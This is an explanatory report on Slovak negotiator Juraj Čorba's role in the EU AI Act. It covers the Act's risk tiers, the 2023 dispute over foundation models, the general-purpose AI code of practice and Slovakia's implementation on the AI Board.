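# Juraj Čorba on the EU AI Act: its negotiation and implementation

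## Čorba's role in negotiating the AI Act and its risk-based approach

Juraj Čorba is a Slovak lawyer and a senior expert on digital regulation at the Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI) in Bratislava. He led Slovakia's negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, at expert level. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its risk-based approach, a company's duties depend on how much harm a use of AI could do. In January 2024 Čorba became chair of the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that sets non-binding standards for economic policy.

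### Career and posts

Čorba came to AI policy from legal practice. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allure and limits of global governance of AI* (2024), the programme for an event that November, he studied law and political science in Bratislava and London and practised as private counsel specialising in EU economic regulation. He also represented Slovakia as its agent before the Court of Justice of the EU. In 2019 he published the script of an experimental graphic novel, *All Those Worlds*, about the moral and professional problems AI raises. According to ITAPA's *Juraj Čorba*, a speaker's biography from a Slovak conference on public-sector technology, he has worked on AI in MIRRI's Digital Agenda Section since 2021. The European Commission proposed the AI Act that year.

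The Act was one of several texts Čorba worked on. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, a biography for a 2024 conference, also credits him with leading Slovakia's expert-level work on the first international AI convention, at the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), and with negotiating the UN's digital compact of 2024. At expert level, a negotiator reads the drafts, argues over them in technical meetings and advises on what the country can accept, but ambassadors and ministers give the country's agreement. The ministry was responsible for the AI Act at national level, as MIRRI (2024) stated when its minister, Richard Raši, discussed the law with the French ambassador.

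Some descriptions of his roles were out of date by late 2026. The OECD's second *Juraj Čorba*, its contributor page for him, still described him in December 2026 as "leading" the AI Act negotiations, more than two years after they ended. The National Center for APEC, a US business association, described that work in the past tense and called him co-chair, with India's Abhishek Singh, of bodies of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD. That post has probably ended. Slovakia and Serbia were the partnership's co-chairs for 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), and ministers from Singapore and Korea chaired its Council in February 2026, according to GPAI (2026). Oxford's organisers introduced him as chair of AIGO in November 2024, but none of these biographies confirms that he still held that post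 two years later.

### The four tiers and one firm's products

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The legislators did most of the sorting in advance by listing uses, so a company determines its duties by checking where its product falls among them rather than by calculating the risk of each product.

Take a Slovak software firm with three products. One ranks job applicants by their CVs. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among its sensitive uses, alongside others in education, policing and border control, so the tool is a high-risk system. Before selling it, the firm has to set up a risk-management process, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy and cybersecurity. It then declares the tool compliant and registers it in an EU database. The employer who buys the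 tool has duties too, such as telling applicants about it. The Act does let the maker of a listed system leave the tier by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It closes that exit to any system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their personal traits is profiling. (A separate route into the tier runs through product law: AI that works as a safety component of, say, a medical device is high-risk if the device already needs an outside assessment.)

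The duty for the firm's customer-service chatbot is much lighter. People must know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The spam filter is in the bottom tier, where the Act adds no requirements for the product, although data protection and consumer law still apply.

If the firm then offered employers a webcam feature that infers how their staff feel, the Act would ban it unless it served a medical or safety purpose. Yordanova's lecture slides, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), list emotion recognition at work and in education, along with social scoring, as examples of unacceptable risk.

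The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first revision of the AI Act, keeps the risk tiers but postpones and simplifies some of the duties. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on it in May 2026, as Cyprus Mirror's *EU Lawmakers Back Softer AI Act After Pressure From Industry* (2026) reported.

### From the working party to entry into force

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Návrh nariadenia Európskeho parlamentu a Rady, ktorým sa stanovujú harmonizované pravidlá* (2022), the Slovak version of a note to ministers. In the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, the text went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. There, officials from each member state go through a proposal article by article, chaired by the country that holds the six-month presidency. Unresolved issues go to the ambassadors, in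 a committee known as Coreper, and then to ministers.

A national expert can speak in the meetings, send written comments, and circulate informal papers, called non-papers, alone or with allies, but the presidency drafts the text. A paper by the Czech Presidency of the Council of the EU (2022) shows how this routinely works. The presidency identified four unresolved issues, set out policy options for each, and asked delegations to state their preferences on 5 July. It planned to redraft the text by the end of that month and wanted written comments on the whole of it by 2 September. Persuasion matters a great deal for a small country because passing a law in the Council takes 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population, and Slovakia has a little over 1%.

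Ministers debated the proposal by video on 14 October 2021, and several called for effective enforcement and a light governance structure, according to the Council of the EU (2021). Slovakia's fullest surviving contribution is its early comments on the first 29 articles, which were circulated to the working party on 3 November, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Slovakia entered a general scrutiny reservation, meaning that it was still examining the text and had committed to nothing, and complained that the deadline was too short for it to draft amendments.

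Several of the comments concern the foundations of the risk-based approach. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to say whether the EU had the power to pass the law, since it covered aspects of justice, education, social benefits and security, areas where member states have their own powers. It noted that court challenges to earlier EU measures on data flows and data retention had succeeded. It also questioned how far the Commission could amend the law by itself. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list of techniques that count as AI and add uses to the high-risk list, but EU treaties allow such delegation only for non-essential parts of a law. The list of high-risk uses is arguably the most essential part of the AI Act. The final Act dropped the list of techniques but kept the Commission's power to amend the high-risk list.

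Slovakia's other major complaint was that the Commission had modelled the proposal on EU product-safety law, in which a maker shows that a product meets technical standards, many of them written by private bodies. Slovakia doubted that this approach, which works for lifts and toys, would work for fundamental rights, and it wanted tools for protecting rights and health as explicit as those for safety. It linked this concern to the lowest risk tier. Because the law would harmonise the rules fully, Slovakia argued, every use that it neither banned nor restricted would automatically count as "legitimate, lawful and proportionate". That would include harmful uses nobody in Brussels had foreseen, as well as harmless ones such as spam filters. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter, later made a related criticism of the finished law, arguing that many of its key provisions hand regulatory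 tasks to AI providers themselves, with too little oversight and too few means of redress.

The comments are attributed to Slovakia rather than to any individual. Čorba may well have drafted the passages on legal basis, which would fit his experience as a former agent before the EU's top court, but any careful government lawyer could have raised the same points.

In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency clarified in a partial compromise that national security stayed outside the law, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency's work* reported ahead of the ministers' meeting of 3 December. Slovakia had asked about that boundary a month before, but the timing does not show that its paper caused the change. In February 2022 Slovakia was among 21 states whose comments on Articles 30 to 85 appear in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence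 Act* (2022).

On 29 March 2022, CERAI (2022), the ministry's standing commission on the ethics and regulation of AI, adopted an opinion on the banned and high-risk tiers. The opinion was the commission's advice, not Čorba's own view or the government's formal position. Slovakia had asked the previous November for a definition of "subliminal techniques", the hidden manipulation that the proposal would ban. CERAI defined them as techniques that can compromise a person's ability to decide independently without the person realising it. It also welcomed the extension of the ban on social scoring from public authorities to everyone.

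The final Act met some of CERAI's requests but not others. Its ban on social scoring covers private firms, as CERAI asked, but it lacks the definition of subliminal techniques that CERAI wanted. CERAI also wanted deepfake generators classed as high-risk, but the Act subjects them to a labelling duty instead. It asked for the same safeguards for live and recorded biometric identification by police, but the Act still treats the two differently. Eight months before ChatGPT appeared, CERAI also proposed that users disclose machine-written text that would pass as human. The Act requires this for published text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

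By autumn 2022 Slovakia was building alliances on AI governance. It held expert workshops from 6 to 8 September, following up its own non-paper of December 2021. In October the *Non-paper on AI Governance and the Wider Context of Governance* (2022), from Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia, backed the Czech plan to agree a Council position by the end of the year but called for stronger enforcement structures first. "Once set up, governance structures tend to last," the five countries warned. They proposed a permanent EU-level mechanism, with a pool of independent experts, to help national authorities assess AI systems and interpret the law. They also wanted a contingency plan in case too few systems could complete their assessments in time, as had already happened with software under the EU's medical device rules.

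The five states' most original request was for continuous analysis of systemic risks, modelled on the work of the board that monitors the EU's financial system. They meant risks that arise when many AI systems interact with each other and with society. Classifying products one at a time can miss these risks, because systems that are harmless individually may do damage together. The final Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It does provide for a scientific panel of independent experts whom national authorities can call on, which is close to what the five states wanted. But other governments also wanted expert support, and the five states together hold only about 6% of the EU's population, so the similarity is weak evidence that they influenced the Act.

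The ambassadors sent the text to ministers on 25 November 2022. On 6 December the ministers agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, or general approach, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022). The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, and the Council, Parliament and Commission began the closed negotiations known as the trilogue. National experts lose direct control at that stage because the presidency speaks for all 27 governments, but they work on its negotiating instructions between rounds. The three institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after a late dispute over foundation models.

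The ambassadors endorsed the deal on 2 February 2024, and the Slovak Republic (2024) attached a statement to the minutes. Half of it returned to Slovakia's argument from November 2021 that private, non-professional use of AI could be at least as dangerous as professional use, and that the law should either cover it or leave states free to do so. The final Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. Slovakia therefore recorded its view that the Act does not stop member states from regulating such use themselves. Such statements carry little legal weight, because the Court of Justice disregards them when interpreting a law unless the law's wording reflects them.

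Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, as Euronews' *AI Act* reported. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August, 20 days after publication.

### The definition of AI and the OECD

In the other half of its February statement, Slovakia encouraged the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system further and to keep it closely aligned with the work of bodies such as the OECD. The rest of the Act depends on this definition, because software that doesn't meet it isn't covered by any of the risk tiers.

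The OECD defined AI systems before the EU did. It adopted its Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, in May 2019 and revised the definition on 8 November 2023, according to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Both the revised text and the Act describe an AI system as machine-based, pursuing "explicit or implicit objectives", and inferring from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

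The two definitions differ in where they put autonomy. The OECD defines an AI system and then notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The Act moves both traits into the definition itself, where a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit" adaptiveness. A lawyer could therefore argue that software with no autonomy escapes the Act, which is harder to argue from the OECD's wording. In practice, inference is the main test in both texts, because it separates AI from programs that only follow rules written by people.

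Čorba's part in this convergence is easy to overstate, because he took over AIGO about two months after the OECD revised its definition, and after the trilogue had ended. Others had also pushed for it, including the German MEP Axel Voss, who told Mangin in *AI Act, Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR* that the Act's definition should rest more on the OECD's. In *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), its vision for AI in Slovakia, MIRRI made the broad claim that through AIGO, GPAI and the EU's AI Board, Slovakia directly shapes regulation in line with its national interests. The February statement fits that ambition, since it asked the EU to follow the OECD, where a Slovak official, Čorba, had just become chair of AIGO.

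### What Čorba has written himself

The clearest text under Čorba's name is *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article of 20 May 2024. He wrote it with Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government official, and OECD staff members Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset. The article carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own.

Their subject was the revision of the OECD's AI Principles, the values and policy advice in the 2019 Recommendation. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* reports that ministers adopted the changes on 3 May in response to general-purpose and generative AI. The changes listed by the OECD include an explicit reference to environmental sustainability and a call for governments to make their AI rules work together. Čorba and his co-authors add safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information.

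Two of their arguments bear on risk-based regulation. The first is that the Principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations. They write that hypothetical scenarios belong in separate horizon-scanning work. They think this keeps the Principles actionable, and for the same reason they defend the OECD's preference for terms such as fairness and transparency over "ethics", which they consider too subjective and culturally dependent. The second is that the Principles are flexible because they are not binding, so 47 jurisdictions with different cultures and economies can each adapt them at their own pace. If those jurisdictions also share a definition of AI, their laws can be "different but not conflicting".

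Čorba had just spent three years on a binding regulation that leaves member states little room to set their own rules, but the two positions are compatible. The authors expect governments to turn the Principles into national rules, and write that those choices will decide whether AI is trustworthy in critical areas. A single market also needs one set of rules more than 47 separate jurisdictions do.

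Čorba also sat on the "Regulation of AI" panel at the ITAPA conference, with Michal Číž of the digital-policy group SAPIE, Tomáš Jucha of the American Chamber of Commerce in Slovakia and Matúš Mesarčík of the Kempelen Institute, a Slovak AI research centre. The session's page, *Discussion "Regulation of AI"*, has biographies of the speakers but no transcript, so it does not show what he argued.

### The trouble with sorting by use

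The main objection to the Act's method is that some models have no single use. Suppose the Slovak firm builds its CV tool, chatbot and spam filter on one language model, bought from a large American developer. The developer sells the model for no particular purpose, so the model falls under none of the listed uses. The Slovak firm has to meet all the high-risk duties for the CV tool, including documenting data and tests it may never have seen. If the model is biased, the bias enters every product built on it, but rules that apply only to specific uses don't cover the model itself.

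Treating the model itself as high-risk because somebody could use it to screen CVs would place the heaviest duties on its developer, even though most customers use it for harmless work such as filtering spam.

Sorting AI systems by use still has considerable advantages. Harm usually depends on what people do with a system. The same error is a nuisance in a spam filter, but in a recruitment tool it can keep an applicant from getting a job. Lists of uses also go out of date more slowly than lists of techniques. The EU kept its risk tiers for uses and added separate duties for general-purpose models. These models fit awkwardly among the tiers, as Yordanova's diagram of the risk-based approach shows. It gives general-purpose AI its own band between minimal and limited risk, although general-purpose AI is a kind of technology and the bands around it describe uses.

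Čorba and his co-authors do not address this objection in the OECD article. Their preference for tangible risks would suit a law organised around uses, but the article is about the Principles and does not discuss the Act's tiers. Čorba did work on the problem as chair of a Reflection Group of European policymakers on general-purpose AI, which received operational support from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

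## General-purpose AI models and the code of practice

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, but people soon used language models in ways it had not anticipated. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a journal article, describes how lawyers in the United States and South Africa filed court papers containing precedents that a model had invented. The proposal treated AI that helps judges as high-risk, but not AI that helps lawyers. It would have required the developer of an all-purpose chatbot to do little more for these lawyers than tell them they were dealing with a machine.

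The Council first tried to regulate general-purpose AI models through the high-risk tier. In 2022 the French presidency applied some duties to general-purpose AI that could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI meet all the high-risk requirements, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Since almost any language model could become part of a high-risk system such as a recruitment tool, this came close to treating all of them as high-risk. Ministers softened this in December 2022 by leaving the Commission to adapt the requirements later.

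In June 2023 the European Parliament instead put duties on the underlying "foundation models", whatever the risk of the products built on them. That spring Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, had argued that lawmakers had written their AI rules for conventional models rather than large generative ones. They proposed an approach closer to the Act's original method, with rules focused on specific high-risk applications and mainly transparency duties for developers. They reasoned that a developer cannot foresee and manage the risks of every possible use.

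### The dispute of November 2023

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise by proposing to sort the models into tiers by how capable or widespread they were, with stricter duties at the top. In a note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the presidency referred to "very capable foundation models" and general-purpose AI "used at scale", and suggested that levies on both could pay for staff at a new AI Office. The trilogue of 24 October moved towards a tiered approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*.

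On 9 November, delegates in the Council's telecommunications working party opposed the plan, objecting to any regulation of foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* named France and Germany among the opponents. Italy joined them in a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*.

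The three governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the underlying models. Developers would have to produce a model card describing the model's size, intended use and limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. An EU body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could add them only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, and only after a further impact assessment.

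Industrial policy was part of the motive. The paper mentioned letting European players emerge, and two of them, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. But the three states also had a reasonable legal argument, because they were defending the principle on which the Commission had built its proposal. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* called the paper a U-turn, which is a little harsh, since the Council's position of December 2022 had also regulated general-purpose systems rather than models.

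The plan was weak because it did very little for the companies that build on a model. Only the model's developer can fix a bias that the Slovak firm's CV tool inherits. A model card might have warned the firm, but the developer would have faced no penalty for a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) called some states' wish to exempt generative AI "highly irresponsible", partly because the deadlock threatened the entire Act.

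On 27 November the Spanish presidency was still telling negotiators that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. But the next day it sent ambassadors a second note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), which proposed binding duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. Providers would have to demonstrate compliance, either by following a code of practice or in some other way. The presidency described the obligations as "very limited", presumably with France, Germany and Italy in mind.

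The deal of 9 December kept this structure. France, Germany and Italy got the codes they wanted, but as a way to meet binding duties, and they had to accept the two tiers they had opposed.

The Council papers and press reports on the dispute do not record which side Slovakia took. It had supported the Council's position of December 2022, which ministers adopted unanimously, and its statement of February 2024 dealt with other matters. Slovakia had no domestic developer comparable to Mistral to protect, and MIRRI's *Vizia AI pre Slovensko* (2025) rejected the idea of building Slovak foundation models from scratch. A country that buys its models has an interest in binding duties for the sellers, but this is not evidence of what Slovakia's negotiators argued in 2023.

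### What the Act requires of model providers

After intense debate the EU decided to regulate general-purpose AI at the level of the model, as Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* puts it. Every provider of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation, covering matters such as training and testing, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
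- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The second duty gives the Slovak firm a legal basis for getting from the developer the information its CV tool requires. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create, report serious incidents, protect the models and their hardware against intruders, and evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The Spanish draft would have required evaluation of every general-purpose model, but the final Act limits that duty to models with systemic risk.

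A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes them when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the figure from two numbers, the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and its training tokens (the words and word fragments it learned from). Each token costs about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

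6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was about this size. With the same training data, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The Spanish draft had set the threshold at 10^26, so the presumption would not have applied to the 400-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further for a particular job, rarely brings a customer close to these numbers. Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original computation, which for the Slovak firm's model would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the firm trained the model on another 100 million tokens of recruitment text, it would use 2.4 × 10^20 operations, about one fifty-thousandth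 of that threshold.

The threshold is a crude measure. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model could fall below it, while a large but mediocre one could exceed it. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, though the provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as how many business users it has, and can change the threshold itself. The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

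### How experts wrote the code, and what it asks

The Act tells providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but leaves the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, drawing on a public consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). They also presented their progress to the AI Board, on which the member states sit, according to the Commission's account of the Board's second meeting.

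The chairs then invited comments on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small firms, academics and rightsholders.

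The code has three chapters, of which two, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect the machine-readable signals that website owners use to refuse data collection, and to give rightsholders a way to submit complaints.

The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, and it is by far the most demanding. A signatory writes a framework for managing the risks and sends the AI Office a report on the model's tests and safeguards by the time of its release. It has to examine at least four dangers:

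- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of human control over the model.

It also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board completed their assessments of the code and confirmed that it was an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers who do not sign remain bound by the Act and must show that their own measures satisfy it, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* explains. Signing gives less protection than the Spanish draft offered. Under that draft, authorities would have assumed that companies following an approved code complied unless something showed otherwise. The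 final Act reserves this presumption of conformity for formal European standards.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests had figured heavily in the 2023 dispute. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

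The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement is still incomplete in December 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, meaning those on the market before August 2025.

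### Čorba on the models and their market

Čorba's fullest recorded remarks on these models concern competition. The OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) paraphrases his opening remarks at a Competition Committee hearing in June 2024. He described a long value chain from investment to deployment, with research, skills and venture capital spread unevenly across countries. He warned that training was becoming more complex and expensive, which could keep newcomers out of the market. He also said that the main benefits of AI were not yet confirmed.

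Competition authorities usually analyse one activity at a time, such as the market for cloud computing. Čorba thought this might not be enough for AI and proposed combining it with "entity-based analysis", which looks at everything a company does. He took the idea from finance, where large technology companies have been expanding their roles. He also thought that partnerships between established companies and model developers, such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, called for new kinds of analysis.

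Čorba made this argument about market power, and the summary does not show him applying it to the AI Act. The Act is still a parallel case. It bases its risk tiers on activities, and it has rules for general-purpose models because activities do not capture everything.

Others at the hearing agreed with much of his analysis. Portugal's delegate also named computing resources as a barrier to entry, and the committee's chair, Frédéric Jenny, agreed that these partnerships were not traditional relationships between firms. The EU's delegate was more cautious and said that a partnership between a large and a small company does not necessarily affect competition the way one between two giants would. Yong Lim, a law professor at Seoul National University, said that policy discussions on AI and competition had become more precautionary and moved away from their traditional focus on evidence and effects.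 This is also a fair criticism of Čorba's approach, because looking at the whole company can make size itself seem suspicious before anyone has shown harm.

In November 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School, Čorba still chaired the Reflection Group of European policymakers on general-purpose AI. The group's work should be the best guide to his thinking on the subject, but it appears to have published nothing, and its members and starting date are not public. Its name suggests a forum where officials could discuss the models away from formal negotiations. The Future Society, which supported the group's work, argued in 2023 for a tiered system of binding duties, but that does not show that Čorba or the officials in the group agreed.

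Čorba also gave a speech at Oxford on 27 November 2024, two weeks after the first draft of the code came out. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group drafting the code's rules on identifying and assessing risks, was on the panel that followed. According to the programme, the discussion would cover what the UN could achieve and whether competing blocs of AI governance would emerge. There appears to be no public recording of Čorba's speech, so it is unclear whether he discussed the code.

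### Criticism of the code from both sides

In early 2025, while the experts were still drafting, Euronews reported industry's complaint that the code contradicted copyright law. When Meta refused to sign that July, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection has some merit for the safety chapter, which turns a few lines of law into a long set of commitments. But a provider that dislikes those commitments can comply another way, and without a code it would have had to guess what the AI Office wanted.

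Critics on the other side thought the drafters had conceded too much. The third draft required companies to examine a short list of systemic risks but largely left several others, including risks to fundamental rights, to their judgment. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, left the process over the treatment of threats to reliable information. The final code kept the short mandatory list but also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. Signatories still set their own limits on acceptable risk, so the code's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the AI Office has the staff and expertise to challenge them. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, nevertheless regard the code as the world's first major effort to make high-level AI safety principles concrete.

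Čorba does not appear to have taken a public position on the code, and his known views do not put him clearly on either side. His concern about training costs gives him reason to worry about burdens on newcomers. The compute threshold partly addresses that worry, because a developer that can afford 10^25 operations can usually afford a safety team as well. The preference for tangible risks in his 2024 article with OECD colleagues is harder to reconcile with the safety chapter, which requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine loss of human control. It is not known whether he would call that risk hypothetical, and the article was about non-binding principles rather than duties for a few very large developers.

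## Slovakia on the AI Board and in national implementation

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models from Brussels, but national authorities do most of the other checking. In its brief, the think tank interface calls them the main "on-the-ground enforcers" of the AI Act. A Slovak authority, for example, would check the Slovak firm's CV tool. The member states coordinate this work through the AI Board, which first met on 10 September 2024 and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission.

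### How the Board works

Each member state appoints one representative to the AI Board for three years and can renew the appointment once, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*, the current text of the Board's rules. The representative needs enough authority at home to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act. The AI Office attends without a vote, provides the secretariat and prepares the agendas. The EU's data protection supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part as observers.

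One of the national representatives chairs the Board. Hungary took the chair during its Council presidency in 2024, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary chairs European AI Board* (2024), and Poland, which held the next presidency, chaired the March 2025 meeting. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority (18 of 27), so Slovakia's vote on them counts as much as Germany's, unlike in the Council, where population matters and Slovakia has far less weight.

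The Board advises and coordinates, but it can't fine a company or order a product off the market. It discusses the Commission's guidelines and draft implementing rules, and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It has assessed the code of practice for general-purpose models and endorsed a paper on how the Act fits with EU rules on medical devices. In July 2026 it confirmed that a code on labelling AI-generated content was adequate.

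The Board's sub-groups do much of the detailed work. Two are permanent, one for market surveillance authorities and one on notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products before sale. The Board can create others. In September 2025 it set up one on transparency, and the AI Office asked each state to nominate one "technical-level representative", according to the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025). A small ministry probably has to send the same few people to several groups, while a large one can send a different specialist to each.

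### Who has represented Slovakia

The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the first meeting names institutions rather than people, and for Slovakia it names only MIRRI. Slovakia also attended the March 2025 meeting, but the minutes identify participants by country code.

The first person known to have served on the European AI Board for Slovakia is Radoslav Štefánek, the government's plenipotentiary for AI. He wrote of "serving on the European AI Board" in *Beyond Compliance*, an article for AmCham Slovakia's magazine (2026). Maschkanova writes in *AI Legislative Guide* that the government appointed a plenipotentiary on 4 July 2025. Štefánek had previously led digital projects at MIRRI and managed state railway companies (AmCham Slovakia, 2026). His article does not say when he joined the Board or whether he is Slovakia's full representative or an alternate.

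No public record appears to place Čorba on the Board or in one of its sub-groups. His OECD contributor page mentions OECD expert groups on risk and accountability and on AI futures, but its text dates from the negotiations, before the Board existed. His more recent biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024* lists his OECD and negotiating roles but does not mention the Board. He could have attended as one of the ministry's experts, which the attendance list would not show, but there is no evidence that he did.

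### What each state has to build

The Act applies directly in every member state, but it leaves the machinery of enforcement to national law. A state has to set up:

- at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, test AI systems and order corrections;
- at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies;
- rules on penalties, including who imposes them and how a company can appeal;
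- a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before release;
- a single contact point for the public and for other authorities.

*A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása* (2025), a briefing from the Hungarian parliament's information service (Képviselői Információs Szolgálat), explains that the two kinds of authority can be any type of public body, including an existing one such as a competition authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities and set penalties.

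The Act itself caps fines for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the cap is the lower of the two, so if the Slovak firm has a turnover of €4 million, it risks at most €120,000. But somebody in Slovakia still needs the legal power to impose the fine.

At the Board's meeting of 24 March 2025, members compared their progress and reported problems with resources and with finding technical expertise, according to the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). Several said that successful implementation depended on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. Several also wanted guidance on notifying authorities and notified bodies, and members asked for a more coordinated approach to penalties. The AI Office promised to work on guidance on both subjects. The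 minutes do not attribute any of this to particular states. They record a government's position only if its representative requests it during the meeting, so it is not known what Slovakia said, if anything.

These shortages hurt small administrations most because a country with fewer companies to inspect still needs much the same range of expertise. The Act requires authorities in every member state to have staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. If this took at least ten specialists, Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, would need about fifteen times as many per inhabitant as Germany.

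The Act's scientific panel, which resembles the expert pool that Slovakia and its allies requested in 2022, can help with difficult cases but can't do a national authority's daily work.

### Slovakia's delayed AI law

In June 2024 Ivan Ivančin, a state secretary at MIRRI, told a conference in Bratislava that Slovakia should settle its system of authorities in July 2025 and have a sandbox working by July 2026 (Krištofičová, *Slovak Digital Coalition Summit 2024*). This timetable would have met the Act's deadlines a few weeks early.

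Slovakia missed the first of those dates. On 1 August 2025, a day before the EU deadline, its draft law was in review between ministries, the first stage of the Slovak legislative procedure. Maschkanova, a lawyer at the Bratislava firm Čechová & Partners, wrote that the draft was meant to apply from 1 January 2026. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a survey of national authorities that ran until July 2025, found that most other states were late too.

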